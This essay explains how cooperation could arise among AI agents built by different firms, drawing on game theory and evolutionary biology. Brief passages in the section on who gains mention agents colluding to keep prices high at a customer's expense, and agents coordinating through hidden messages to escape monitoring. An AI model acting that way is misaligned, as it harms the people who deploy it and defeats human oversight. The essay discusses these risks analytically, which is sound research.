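# Why cooperation may emerge among separately built AI systems

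## The question and the ideas it needs

AI agents are computer programs that work towards a goal by taking a series of actions, rather than only answering questions. Companies increasingly run them where they interact with other companies' agents. Suppose a food wholesaler's purchasing agent asks a haulage firm's scheduling agent for a delivery on Wednesday. The scheduling agent has data showing that a bridge on the route closes that day and that Tuesday's lorry is half empty, which would be useful to the wholesaler. The purchasing agent has a forecast of next month's orders, which would help the haulier plan. Neither firm designed its agent with the other in mind, and neither agent's instructions mention sharing such information.

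What would make these two agents exchange information or help each other, and keep doing so? Such meetings are no longer unusual. A technical standard called A2A lets an agent publish a description of what it can do, so that agents from other makers can find it and hand it tasks. More than 150 organisations back the standard, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). But a standard like this determines only how a message travels, not whether the scheduling agent mentions the bridge.

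The two firms could sign a contract and instruct their agents to share forecasts, which would be cooperation by design. Cooperation is harder to explain among separately built systems, meaning AI systems that different developers made, or that serve different purposes, and that have no shared design for working together.

### What an agent is

Most current agents run on a language model, a neural network that a developer has trained on large amounts of text. By itself, a language model takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the software that turns a model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model plans a next step, the software carries it out and returns the outcome to the model as new text, and the loop repeats. In the haulage case, the model might write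 that it needs Tuesday's remaining capacity, the software would query the firm's database, and the model would use the answer in its reply to the wholesaler. Reid and colleagues call a system an agent only if it has such a loop. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines agents more loosely, as any system that takes in its surroundings and acts on them partly on its own initiative, using tools when a goal requires them.

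The loop matters for cooperation because it lets an agent change its behaviour in response to what its counterpart does. A program that answers one query and stops has no chance to reciprocate.

Words such as "help" and "cooperate" usually describe people, so they suggest motives that AI systems may not have. Reid and colleagues define such words by behaviour, so an agent "plans" if it produces outputs that people would associate with planning in a human. "Helps", "refuses" and "colludes" are best read the same way. They describe what an agent does and who gains or loses by it, but leave open whether the agent has anything like an intention.

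### Cooperation and its neighbours

Cooperation means acting in a way that benefits another party, whether or not the actor gives something up. The scheduling agent cooperates if it reports the bridge closure, even if sending the message uses almost no resources.

That definition is wide, and some biologists prefer a narrower one. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) call a behaviour cooperation only if natural selection has favoured it at least partly because it benefits the recipient. An elephant produces dung to get rid of waste, and a dung beetle gets a meal from it, but it seems odd to say that the elephant is cooperating. Similarly, two species of bacteria may each feed on the other's waste. Both gain, but under the narrower definition this is not cooperation unless one species evolves to produce more waste because the extra feeds the other, which then produces more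 in return.

AI agents can also help others incidentally. A haulier's agent that posts a timetable for the firm's existing customers also helps any other purchasing agent that reads it. The wide definition counts this as cooperation, and an observer can apply that definition without knowing why the behaviour exists. The narrow test is probably the better guide to whether the help will last. Other agents lose access to the timetable as soon as the haulier has a reason to put it behind a password, whereas an agent that gets something back from helping has at least one reason to continue.

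Cooperation that benefits each party immediately, so that neither is tempted to stop, is called mutualism. (West and colleagues would reserve "mutualism" for cooperation between species and otherwise use "mutual benefit".) Defection is refusing to help when mutual help would leave both parties better off. If the forecast would take a week to prepare and save the haulier ten minutes, refusing to prepare it is sensible and does not count as defection.

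Collusion is cooperation among some parties at the expense of others, or against the wishes of those who deployed them. If the haulier's agent and a rival haulier's agent settle into keeping prices high, they are cooperating with each other at the wholesaler's expense. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat collusion as one of three ways a group of agents can go wrong. In the other two, the agents fail to cooperate when people want them to, either because they share a goal but cannot align their actions (miscoordination) or because their goals differ (conflict).

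### Why a single meeting favours defection

The simplest model of the haulage case is the donation game. Each party chooses whether to help the other, without seeing the other's choice. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the other party's by a larger amount b. Let b be 3 and c be 1. The table shows the scheduling agent's payoff first in each cell and the purchasing agent's second.

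| | Purchasing agent helps | Purchasing agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling agent helps | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Scheduling agent refuses | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the purchasing agent helps, the scheduling agent gets 2 by helping back and 3 by refusing. If the purchasing agent refuses, the scheduling agent gets −1 by helping and 0 by refusing. Refusing yields 1 more either way, and the same holds for the purchasing agent. Two agents that each maximise their own payoff therefore both refuse and get 0 each, although they would get 2 each if both helped. A situation like this, in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma.

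In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, the mathematical biologist Nowak (2006) gives the general form of one player's payoffs as b − c when both cooperate, −c for cooperating alone, b for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 when both defect. A player therefore gains c by defecting, whatever the other does. Raising the benefit b from 3 to 300 makes mutual defection far more wasteful but does not change the incentive to defect. Talking beforehand does not help much either, since an agent that has promised to cooperate still faces the same four payoffs, unless it would be worse off for breaking the promise.

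This result assumes that the two parties meet once, that nobody else learns what they did, and that neither has any stake in the other's payoff. Repeated meetings and reputations change the calculation, and so does a small change in the act itself. Suppose that helping also returns 2 to the helper immediately, perhaps because telling the wholesaler about the half-empty lorry fills it. Mutual help then yields 4 each and helping alone yields 1, while refusing still yields 3 if the other party helps and 0 if it doesn't. Helping is now better by 1 whatever the other party does. This is called mutualism, and it requires neither cleverness nor trust. Much of the disagreement over whether separately built agents will cooperate is about which of these two payoff tables their real encounters resemble.

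Cooperative AI is the research field that studies such problems in machines. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the field's founding agenda, argued that AI research had put too much effort into games of pure rivalry, such as chess and Go. It said researchers should also study how people and machines can improve their joint welfare by understanding one another, communicating, making commitments and building institutions.

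In support, Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of games with two players and two options each. Ranking the outcomes from best to worst for each player gives 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interest in common. This counts possible games, not how often each kind occurs in a freight market, but it suggests that pure conflict is the special case. They add that pure conflict is rare once there is a third player, because two of the three will usually have something to gain by working together, "if only against the third player". These shared interests create many opportunities for collusion as well as cooperation.

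### How separate the parties are

Much of the experimental evidence on cooperation among AI systems comes from copies of a single model talking to each other. That is a long way from a haulier and a wholesaler. Four degrees of separateness help in judging how far a result carries:

- Copies of one model. The same network runs twice, perhaps with different instructions. What one copy would do is a good guide to what the other will do, so cooperation here reveals the least about strangers.
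- Different models from one developer, such as a large model and a cheaper small one. They are likely to share much of their training data and the developer's rules about how a model should behave.
- Models from different developers. The training methods and rules differ, though the models have probably learned from a good deal of the same public text.
- Systems with different purposes and owners. Here the goals themselves pull apart, as they do for a buyer and a seller.

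The last degree is about whom an agent works for, while the others are about where its model came from, and the two can vary independently. The haulier and the wholesaler may both rent the same language model, in which case their agents are copies with opposed interests. Or one company may run models from three developers on a single job, with no conflict of interest. To interpret any experiment, we therefore need to know how alike the models were and how alike their goals were. Studies in which both differ bear most directly on cooperation between strangers.

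Similarity between models could itself affect cooperation. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same underlying model may reason about one another more easily. Agents with different owners may never have trained together, in which case they have to rely on their experience with earlier partners when they deal with new ones.

AI systems that share an origin can still have incompatible habits. Hammond and colleagues took two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, and gave one further training on the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of moving left. In simulated driving, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 runs without the extra training and in 31 of 40 with it. The two specialised models had the same goal and nearly the same training, which shows that a little separate training can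 undo coordination even when neither model has a reason to defect. GPT-3.5 is many generations old, and current agents might settle the matter easily if they had time to exchange a message, so the figures illustrate the problem but don't predict how often it will occur.

The setting also affects what cooperation shows. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If the haulier and the wholesaler meet in an online marketplace that expels agents for withholding information, they may be helpful because of that rule. Cooperation in an open environment would be better evidence that it can arise without enforcement, but it is harder to observe because no single party sees the whole exchange.

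### Three things "emerge" can mean

People who write that cooperation "emerges" among AI systems can have quite different processes in mind.

One is selection over generations. Strategies that earn more become more common and those that earn less die out, without any individual learning. In animals, this happens through reproduction. Something similar happens to AI agents if firms keep and copy the ones that bring in good deals and switch off the rest.

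A tendency to cooperate can also arise during training, when a developer adjusts a network until its outputs match examples or earn reward. A model trained on human writing, for example, has learned from many accounts of people returning favours and punishing cheats.

Cooperation can also come from reasoning during the exchange. An agent with no particular tendency to help may still work out that sharing the forecast today will probably get it a better slot next week.

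These explanations can all be true of the same act. West and colleagues make a similar point about animals, where biologists distinguish the mechanism that produces a behaviour from the survival value that explains why it exists. A bird feeds its chicks because their begging triggers feeding, and also because birds that fed their chicks left more descendants.

These explanations make different predictions about what happens when helping no longer benefits the agent that helps. An agent that reasoned its way to helping should stop within the same conversation. An agent that helps out of trained habit may continue even when it loses by doing so. Under selection alone, no individual agent changes, but the mix of agents shifts as owners replace the ones that do worse. Experimenters can test these predictions by varying the payoffs, which is safer than relying on an agent's written reasoning,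 because that reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the action.

Training also makes it harder to distinguish emergent cooperation from designed cooperation. Developers generally train language models to be helpful to their users. If the scheduling agent shares the news about the bridge unasked, this may be helpfulness towards people extending to another firm's software. It seems fair to call that emergent, since nobody aimed for it, but it is less surprising than two indifferent systems learning that helping benefits them.

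### Who gains, and why biology comes into it

More cooperation among agents is not always good for people. The wholesaler gets its food on time if the agents share what they have, but it pays too much if the hauliers' agents collude. Dafoe and colleagues warn that skill at cooperating can help agents exclude outsiders, and that some of the abilities involved are close to those needed for coercion. Reid and colleagues examine several failures, including one in which agents coordinate through hidden messages and so escape monitoring. A review question in the textbook section *Cooperation* raises the possibility that AI systems might come to favour one another as partners because people take much longer to return a favour. This could happen without ill will on anyone's part, but the argument is theoretical and has no measurements behind it.

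Living things provide by far the longest record of when cooperation arises without a designer. Dafoe and colleagues recount that biologists see the history of life as the formation of ever larger cooperative structures, from coalitions of genes to many-celled bodies to the societies of ants, termites and primates. Competition continued throughout this process.

The parallel is limited, because success in evolution means leaving offspring, and a purchasing agent has none. Dafoe and colleagues also expect machines to cooperate differently from humans, communicating faster and more fully, following rational decision-making more closely, and perhaps using languages that people find hard to interpret. Still, the degrees of separateness have rough counterparts in nature. Copies of one model resemble clones or close relatives, and biologists have good reasons to expect those to help each other.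 A haulier's agent and a wholesaler's agent running on different models are more like two species, with no common inheritance to explain why either would help the other.

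## Theory from biology: when helping others pays

When partners meet at random, natural selection works against those who lower their own payoff to help others. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a defector earns 1 more than a helper whatever the partner does. If payoffs are counted in offspring, the defectors' share of the population grows until no helpers are left. The average payoff is 2x, where x is the share of helpers, so it falls towards 0.

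Yet cells cooperate in bodies and ants cooperate in colonies. Biologists have several explanations, and each relies on something missing from random one-off meetings, such as kinship or reputation. Some apply only to relatives, and the closest AI equivalent of relatives is copies of one model. Others apply to strangers and even to different species, and these matter most for the haulier and the wholesaler.

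### How strategies spread

Theorists describe the takeover by defectors with selection dynamics, rules for how a strategy's share of the population changes as a result of what it earns. The most common is the replicator equation. With two strategies it reads

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D),

where x is the share of cooperators, dx/dt is the rate at which that share changes, and f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. In the one-off donation game f_C − f_D is always −c, so x always falls. It falls fastest when the two types are equally common.

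The replicator equation treats the population as infinite and ignores chance. The Moran process includes chance by modelling a finite population of N individuals. At each step, one individual copies itself, with fitter individuals more likely to do so, and the copy replaces a randomly chosen member. Nowak sets fitness at 1 − ω + ωP, where P is the payoff from the game and ω, between 0 and 1, is how much the game contributes to fitness relative to everything else. If ω is 0, a single newcomer's descendants have a 1/N chance of eventually filling the population. Selection is said to favour a strategy if a single newcomer using it has a better chance than 1/N.

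Both rules can also describe firms choosing which agents to keep. But *Coevolution of public goods game and networks* points out that people often cannot see what strategy a successful person is using, which is a problem for models of this kind. A haulier, for example, knows what its own agent earned last month but probably doesn't know how a competitor instructed a better agent.

### Helping relatives

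The biologist Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, explained help among relatives by counting copies of genes. A gene that makes its bearer help others can spread even though the bearer loses by it, as long as the individuals that benefit are likely enough to carry the same gene. Relatedness, written r, is roughly the chance that they do. It is 1 for identical twins, 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Hamilton's rule is that helping evolves when the relative gains more than 1/r units of fitness for each unit the helper gives up, or

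rb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, helping a sibling passes the test (1.5 against 1) and helping a cousin fails it (0.375 against 1). The same logic limits selfishness, because selection favors taking something from a sibling only if the taker gets at least half of what the sibling loses.

If helping takes little from the helper, r need not be high. Hamilton thought that the average relatedness within a warren was probably enough to explain why rabbits thump the ground to warn of danger. He also thought that grooming, which takes little effort and removes parasites an animal can't reach, could evolve in troops of fairly distant relatives. He cited a study which found that camouflaged moths died sooner after breeding than brightly coloured, bad-tasting ones, as the theory predicts. A camouflaged moth that lives on endangers its neighbours, because a bird that finds it learns what to look for,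 whereas a bird that tries a bad-tasting moth learns to leave its neighbours alone.

An animal that can tell relatives from strangers can save its help for relatives. Herring gulls accept strange chicks placed in the nest during the first two or three days after hatching but drive them away by the end of the first week, about when chicks start to wander. Sooty terns nest on the ground and learn to recognise their young within four days, whereas noddy terns nest in trees, where chicks can't stray, and never learn to recognise theirs. Hamilton admitted that other evidence was weak, and some of it contradicted this pattern. For example, emperor penguins that have lost a chick are eager to foster another bird's chick.

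Helping can also spread among individuals that are not related. Nowak gives a second derivation in which each individual spends a fraction r of its meetings with others that use its own strategy and the rest with random members of the population. When helpers are rare in a population of defectors, they earn rb − c and defectors earn nothing, so helping spreads if rb > c, the same condition as for relatives. This works because helpers meet each other more often than they would by chance. Copies of one language model would do so if they mostly dealt with each other. Agents running on different models could too, but only if something else brought the helpful ones together.

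A label might help cooperators recognize each other. Hamilton considered a gene, or a tightly linked group of genes, that produced a visible feature, the ability to notice that feature in others, and a tendency to help whoever had it. Biologists later named such features "green beards". But a mutant with the beard and without the helpfulness receives help without giving any, and software labels are even easier to copy than biological ones.

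### Returning favours

Kin selection cannot explain help between unrelated individuals. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that such help can evolve if the recipient is likely to return it. Trivers imagined a man who has a one in two chance of drowning unless somebody jumps in to save him, and a rescuer who runs a one in twenty risk of drowning in the attempt. If the two later swap positions, each has exchanged a one in two risk of death for about one in ten. The rescued man would do better by never returning the favour, so the arrangement lasts only if people stop helping those who cheat.

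Biologists' standard model of direct reciprocity is a repeated donation game. After each round the same two players meet again with probability w, so the expected number of rounds is 1 + w + w² + …, or 1/(1 − w). The two strategies are tit for tat, which helps in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, and constant defection, which never helps. Tit for tat had won the computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

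Two tit-for-tat players help each other in every round. Each earns b − c per round, for a total of (b − c)/(1 − w). A constant defector facing tit for tat earns b in the opening round and nothing afterwards, because its partner stops helping. Cooperating is therefore the better reply to tit for tat when

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b.

Multiplying out gives b − c > b − wb, which simplifies to w > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round has to exceed one third. Cooperating earns 4 at w = 0.5 and 2.5 at w = 0.2, while defecting earns 3 in both cases. The table below shows the row player's expected payoffs at w = 0.5.

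| | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 4 | −1 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0 |

A player could also alternate, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next. Against tit for tat at w = 0.5, this earns about 3.3, less than the 4 earned by always cooperating. Alternation breaks even with cooperation at w = c/b, as constant defection does. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), Axelrod and Hamilton showed that if neither constant defection nor alternation can do better against tit for tat, no other strategy can.

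The derivation requires that each player will probably meet the other again, can recognise it, and can tell whether it helped. It doesn't require the players to share ancestors, a species or a design. The haulier's and wholesaler's agents may well meet the requirements if the firms trade every week and keep records.

### Getting started, and other difficulties

In the table, a player whose partner always defects earns 0 by defecting and −1 by playing tit for tat, so a population of defectors is also stable. Nowak notes that this is true however likely another round is. When w > c/b, cooperation can survive once it is common, but it won't necessarily arise. The folk theorem, a more general result in game theory, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes in a repeated game, including full cooperation and endless mutual defection.

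In a population that mixes at random, cooperation spreads only if enough players already cooperate. Let x now be the share of tit-for-tat players, again with w = 0.5. A tit-for-tat player earns 4x − (1 − x), or 5x − 1, and a defector earns 3x. Tit for tat does better only if x is more than one half. Below that, it dies out under the replicator equation.

Reciprocity can start much more easily when players don't mix at random. Suppose tit-for-tat players are very rare but meet one another in a fraction r of their games, perhaps because they live close together. They earn 4r − (1 − r), or 5r − 1, while nearly all defectors meet other defectors and earn 0. Tit for tat therefore spreads if r is more than one fifth. Axelrod and Hamilton proposed that either kinship or this kind of clustering could get reciprocity started.

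Longer relationships lower both thresholds. At w = 0.9, tit for tat can spread once it makes up about 6% of a well-mixed population, or once about 5% of its meetings are with its own kind. Luck can also let it spread from a single player. In a large but finite population of N players, where the game has only a small effect on fitness, that player has a better than 1/N chance of taking over if the population share tit for tat would need is below one third. With these payoffs, that means w above 0.6.

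Kinship and reciprocity also reinforce each other. Without reciprocity, helpers in this example need more than a third of their meetings to be with other helpers, but a one in two chance of another round lowers that threshold to a fifth. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, found the same effect across several kinds of game. Reciprocity alone could not invade a population of defectors, but a little reciprocity greatly reduced the relatedness needed for cooperation.

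Cooperative AI agents may not have to start out rare. If trained helpfulness carries over to other firms' software, a population of agents could begin above the threshold. Whether that helpfulness then survives selection by the agents' owners depends on w and on how well the agents detect being cheated.

Errors are a serious problem for tit for tat. Suppose the haulier's message about the bridge gets lost and the wholesaler's agent takes the silence for a refusal. In the next round the wholesaler's agent refuses to help, while the haulier's agent helps because it was helped the round before. The two then take turns punishing each other, and each averages 1 per round instead of 2 until another error breaks the pattern.

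Theorists have found strategies that recover from mistaken defections. Generous tit for tat sometimes helps after a defection. In a long game, it can help with probability up to about 1 − c/b, or two thirds here, before its partner would do better by always defecting. Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good payoff (2 or 3) and changes it after a bad one (0 or −1). If one of two such players defects by mistake, it defects again in the next round and its partner switches to defection. Both then earn 0, both change, and cooperation resumes. But against a constant defector, win-stay, lose-shift helps every other round and gets exploited each time, so it is poor at establishing cooperation among defectors.

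Keeping track of partners may also take effort that lowers a player's payoff. In the table, tit for tat earns 4 where defection earns 3, so if recognising partners and remembering their moves takes away more than 1 per relationship, defection wins again. Even a tiny loss can undermine tit for tat, because when everyone is cooperating, a player that helps unconditionally keeps the full 4. Such players can spread, and once they are common, defectors can exploit them. Nowak reports that models with noise often cycle between constant defection, tit for tat and unconditional help. For a program that already logs its transactions, remembering moves takes little extra work. Recognising partners may be harder, since a software agent can come back under a new name.

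### Reputation

Parties often help others they will never meet again. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled how this could benefit the helper. In their simulation, each player has a public score that starts at 0, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when it refuses. Each player also has a threshold, k, and helps only recipients whose score is at least k. A player with k = −5 helps everyone, and a player with k = 6 helps no one.

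The simulated population had 100 players. In each generation, 125 random pairs met, with one player as the possible donor and the other as the recipient. A given pair had almost no chance of meeting twice. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 150 generations nearly everyone had k = 0, the strictest strategy that still helps a newcomer, and after 166 generations every other strategy was extinct. The recipient gained ten times what the donor gave up, a ratio that favors cooperation.

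The simplest version of the theory gives a condition much like the ones above. Let q be the probability of knowing another player's reputation, and let cooperators help everyone except known defectors. Among cooperators, a cooperator earns b − c. A defector gets help only from those who don't know what it is, so it earns b(1 − q). Cooperation is stable when b − c > b(1 − q), that is, when

q > c/b.

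With b = 3 and c = 1, the wholesaler's agent would need to know the record of more than a third of the agents it meets. Nowak and Sigmund also derived a minimum number of rounds per lifetime, (bq + c)/(bq − c), since a bad reputation does no harm to a player that never needs help again. Players must average more than 2 rounds at q = 1, more than 5 at q = 0.5, and more than 11 at q = 0.4.

In their simulations, when about ten random onlookers saw each act and nobody else heard of it, cooperative strategies made up on average 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. Players had the same number of interactions at each size, so the difference came from the share of the group that saw each act. AI agents could remove this limit by publishing ratings that everyone can read, but somebody would have to keep the ratings honest.

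When Nowak and Sigmund allowed occasional mutations, cooperation came and went in endless cycles. Among players who all cooperate, those who check scores and those who help everyone do equally well, so unconditional helpers can become common by chance. Defectors then return and take over, until players who check scores push them out again. Cooperation was more robust when defectors tried to invade more often, because the population then still contained enough players who check scores to push them out.

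Simple scoring also perversely takes a point from a player who refuses to help a known cheat, exactly as if that player had cheated. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that selection in their model led to a norm that avoids this. Under this norm, helping a good individual or refusing a bad one earns a good reputation, and doing the reverse earns a bad one. Onlookers therefore have to know the recipient's standing as well as what the donor did. If two onlookers disagree about the recipient, they will also disagree about the donor.

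Reputations can also be false. If defectors pass off a fraction f of their records as clean, the chance of catching one falls from q to q(1 − f), and cooperation then requires q(1 − f) to exceed c/b. With q = 0.5, b = 3 and c = 1, faking a third of the records is enough to undo cooperation. In the network simulations of *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Righi and Takács, 2018), direct reciprocity beat reputation-based strategies unless memory was limited or faulty, which is a reason to prefer first-hand experience where it is available. Where reputation was needed, information from a third party connected to both players worked better than information that could come from anyone.

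### Neighbours and groups

Clustering can sustain helping even among players that never respond to what others do. In the model behind network reciprocity, each individual has k neighbours (a different k from the threshold above), and a cooperator loses c for each neighbour it gives b. At each step a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap, with fitter neighbours more likely to succeed. Offspring therefore live next to their parents, so cooperators tend to have other cooperators as neighbours. Nowak gives the condition for cooperation as b/c > k, for large populations and small effects on fitness. With b = 3 and c = 1, each individual must have fewer than three neighbours.

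Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues, who derived this result in 2006, found that the advantage disappears if a parent is chosen from the whole population first and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. Even when the result holds, an agent that deals with hundreds of firms would need a very high ratio of benefit to cost.

Group selection is more controversial. The idea goes back to Darwin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* illustrates it with vervet monkeys. A monkey that gives an alarm call puts itself at a disadvantage within its group, but a group with many callers survives better than a group with few.

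A simple example shows how both can be true. One group has nine cooperators and one defector, and another has one cooperator and nine defectors. Each member's number of offspring is two plus its average payoff from playing the donation game with the rest of its group. Cooperators' share falls from 90% to 87% in the first group and from 10% to under 5% in the second. But the first group grows from 10 to 38 and the second only to 22, so cooperators' share of the whole population rises from 50% to 57%. If the groups then stay as they are, defectors will eventually take over both. Cooperation lasts only if cooperative groups keep splitting and replacing the others.

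In Nowak's model of this process, cooperation is favoured when b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups. This holds if groups are numerous and rarely split. With ten groups of up to ten members, b/c must exceed 2. Migration raises this threshold to 3 if a group accepts an average of one migrant during its lifetime.

Critics doubt that real groups often behave like this. According to The Conversation's *Origins of altruism*, the interests of the individual almost always win when they conflict with the good of the group, and Hamilton's papers weakened a revival of group selection in the 1960s. Part of the disagreement is about which description to use. Nowak points out that the group model has the same payoff table as kin selection if relatedness, r, is set to m/(m + n), so ten groups of ten correspond to a relatedness of one half. Under either description,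 cooperators have to receive a disproportionate share of the help.

The table gives Nowak's five conditions, with the thresholds at b = 3 and c = 1.

| Route | Condition | Meaning of the symbol | At b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b | r: relatedness | Siblings, but not cousins |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | w: chance of another round | More than 1 in 3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b | q: chance of knowing a reputation | More than 1 in 3 |
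| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | k: neighbours per individual | Fewer than 3 |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | n: maximum group size; m: number of groups | n less than twice m |

When the conditions for kin selection, networks and groups are met, cooperators do better than defectors whether they are rare or common, so a few cooperators can spread. Meeting the condition for either of the two kinds of reciprocity guarantees only that cooperators can resist defectors once they are established.

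### Help without keeping score

All five routes explain help that puts the helper at some disadvantage. Mutualism needs none of them, because the helper benefits from its own action. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse*, a study of mothers that suckle one another's calves, follows a classification that separates "by-product mutualism", in which the benefit to others is a side effect, from reciprocity and kin selection. For example, an animal that joins a herd to be safer makes the others safer too, and one that cheated by staying away would only harm itself.

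Mutualism can still be hard to start if the benefit depends on both parties. Two predators may be able to catch large prey only together, so each does better hunting small prey alone until the other joins in. The table for tit for tat at w = 0.5 has the same structure. Repetition has turned a social dilemma into a coordination problem, which is easier to solve by talking because an agent that expects its partner to cooperate now has a reason to cooperate too.

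The reindeer study lists generalised reciprocity, which means helping anyone after being helped by someone. This rule requires hardly any memory, and an animal following it need not recognise individuals. But the animal will also help defectors, so the rule probably works best in small groups where help soon returns to the animal that gave it.

Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, describes an even simpler rule, which is to walk away from uncooperative partners. Cooperators then stay together, while defectors have to keep finding new partners. Whether defection is worthwhile depends on how long the search takes. With b = 3 and c = 1, a defector that finds a new cooperator every round earns 3 per round, more than the 2 that settled cooperators earn. If each search takes one idle round, the defector averages only 1.5. An online marketplace that makes new partners easy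 to find may therefore weaken this protection against defectors, unless it also makes them easy to identify.

Aktipis adds that cooperators often share according to the recipient's need, without keeping strict accounts. This works like insurance, as long as the parties suffer misfortunes at different times and can't easily fake them. Aktipis also says that larger cooperative systems need increasingly sophisticated and resource-intensive ways to suppress cheats.

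Partner choice removes cheats and can also change what each partner gets. In *Biological Markets*, Noë and Hammerstein (1994) argued that when members of two different classes pair up, individuals compete to be chosen by the best partners, and supply and demand affect the exchange. If one class becomes scarce, what it offers becomes worth more. They applied this to mating, to cooperation within a species and to mutualism between species. The partners exchange goods such as food and shelter, or services such as protection and pollination.

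Reciprocity models usually describe whether fixed partners will cheat, while market models describe who will pair with whom and on what terms. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, point out that mutual benefit does not guarantee an exchange, because an organism may turn down a beneficial trade if another partner offers a better one.

Partners from different species are useful to each other because they differ, as a haulier and a wholesaler do. A plant can make sugar for ants to eat, and the ants can bite the caterpillars that would damage the plant. Such partnerships can also strengthen themselves without either side choosing its partner or punishing cheats, because ants that protect their plant have a healthier plant to feed on.

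Cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, provide an experimental test of the market idea. *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force* describes two kinds of client. Clients with access to several cleaners usually neither queue nor come back if a cleaner ignores them, while clients that live near a single cleaning station do both. The researchers imitated the two kinds with plates that held equal amounts of food, and the cleaners soon learned to serve the plates representing clients with a choice of cleaners first. Both kinds of client still get cleaned, but those with only one station nearby wait longer.

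## Theory for machines: why systems built apart might deal with each other

In most of the biological models, strategies spread through reproduction. AI agents spread because developers train them and customers keep using them, so the biological results apply to AI agents only if something in that process can take the place of fitness, kinship or memory.

### What stands in for fitness, kinship and memory

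A network's training score resembles fitness, since whatever earns a high score becomes more common. The difference is that a developer chooses what to score. In a donation game where the helper gives up 1 point and the recipient gains 3, scoring each agent on its own payoff from one-off games pushes it towards refusing. Scoring two agents on their joint payoff pushes both towards helping, because each act of help adds 2 to the total. Joint scoring therefore produces cooperation without kinship or reputation, although the habit may not extend to agents from outside the team.

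After training, customers select which models get used. This is closer to natural selection than training is, but much noisier. A haulier sees its yearly costs but not the payoff from each favour, and it may choose a model for its price. Developers can also change every copy of a model at once. A single update to a popular model could raise the share of systems playing tit for tat above the level the strategy needs to spread, and another update could remove it.

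Copies of one model have identical weights, the numbers set during training, but this favours cooperation only if the copies can recognise each other or meet more often than chance. Identical weights suggest a relatedness of 1, which is misleading because a gene for helping siblings spreads through the siblings' offspring, while a model spreads when customers buy it, and each customer looks at its own results. Suppose helping takes 1 from the helper and gives the partner 3, one model serves 40% of firms, firms meet at random, and no other model ever helps. If the popular model helps everyone, its customers average 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2 per meeting, while everyone else averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If it helps only its own copies, its customers average 0.4 × (3 − 1) = 0.8 and everyone else gets 0.

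Exact copies are also rare in practice, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* Two agents would need to run the same model at the same numerical precision, with the same surrounding software and instructions. Partial resemblance is much more common, because many users choose among a few leading models. The paper also cites studies that found similar errors and strategic choices in large language models (LLMs) from different companies.

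Memory also works differently for AI agents than for animals. A firm usually owns the record of its past dealings and can give it to the next agent it runs, so a debt can remain after the agent that incurred it is replaced. But an animal that has returned fifty favours is still the same animal, while a firm can change its agent and keep its name. If the haulier replaces its model, the wholesaler's agent may have a year of evidence about a system that is no longer in use.

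The chance of meeting again, w, depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. The two firms may trade for years while each agent runs for a few minutes. If an agent is told to minimise the cost of today's delivery, w is effectively 0, because the agent has no reason to count favours it might receive next month. For the same program told to minimise the year's costs, w is close to 1. Natural selection avoids this problem because fitness depends on offspring over a lifetime. A firm can avoid it by judging its agents on yearly results, but may not think to do so.

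### Gains from different purposes

Differences in purpose also give systems a reason to cooperate. Suppose system A is good at task X, system B is good at task Y, and each needs both tasks done.

| | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| Task X | 1 | 4 |
| Task Y | 4 | 1 |

Working alone, A and B each do 5 units of work. If A does X twice, B does Y twice, and they swap the spare results, each does only 2. Each favour takes the giver 1 unit and saves the receiver 4, so b = 4 and c = 1, and under the rule for direct reciprocity the swap can last if w is above 0.25. This is a low threshold, equivalent to an average of only 1.33 meetings. If A and B were identical, with X taking each of them 1 unit and Y taking 4, each would still do 5 units alone, but no swap could reduce the total.

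Both systems can gain from dividing the work even if A is better than B at both tasks. Suppose X takes A 1 unit of effort and Y takes it 2, while B needs 4 for X and 3 for Y. If each does its own X and Y, A spends 3 units and B spends 7. If A again does both Xs and B both Ys, A spends 2 and B spends 6. Economists call this comparative advantage. The arrangement is harder to sustain, though. A spends 1 unit helping B and saves 2, so it needs the probability of another round, w, to be at least 0.5. B spends 3 to save 4, so it needs w above 0.75.

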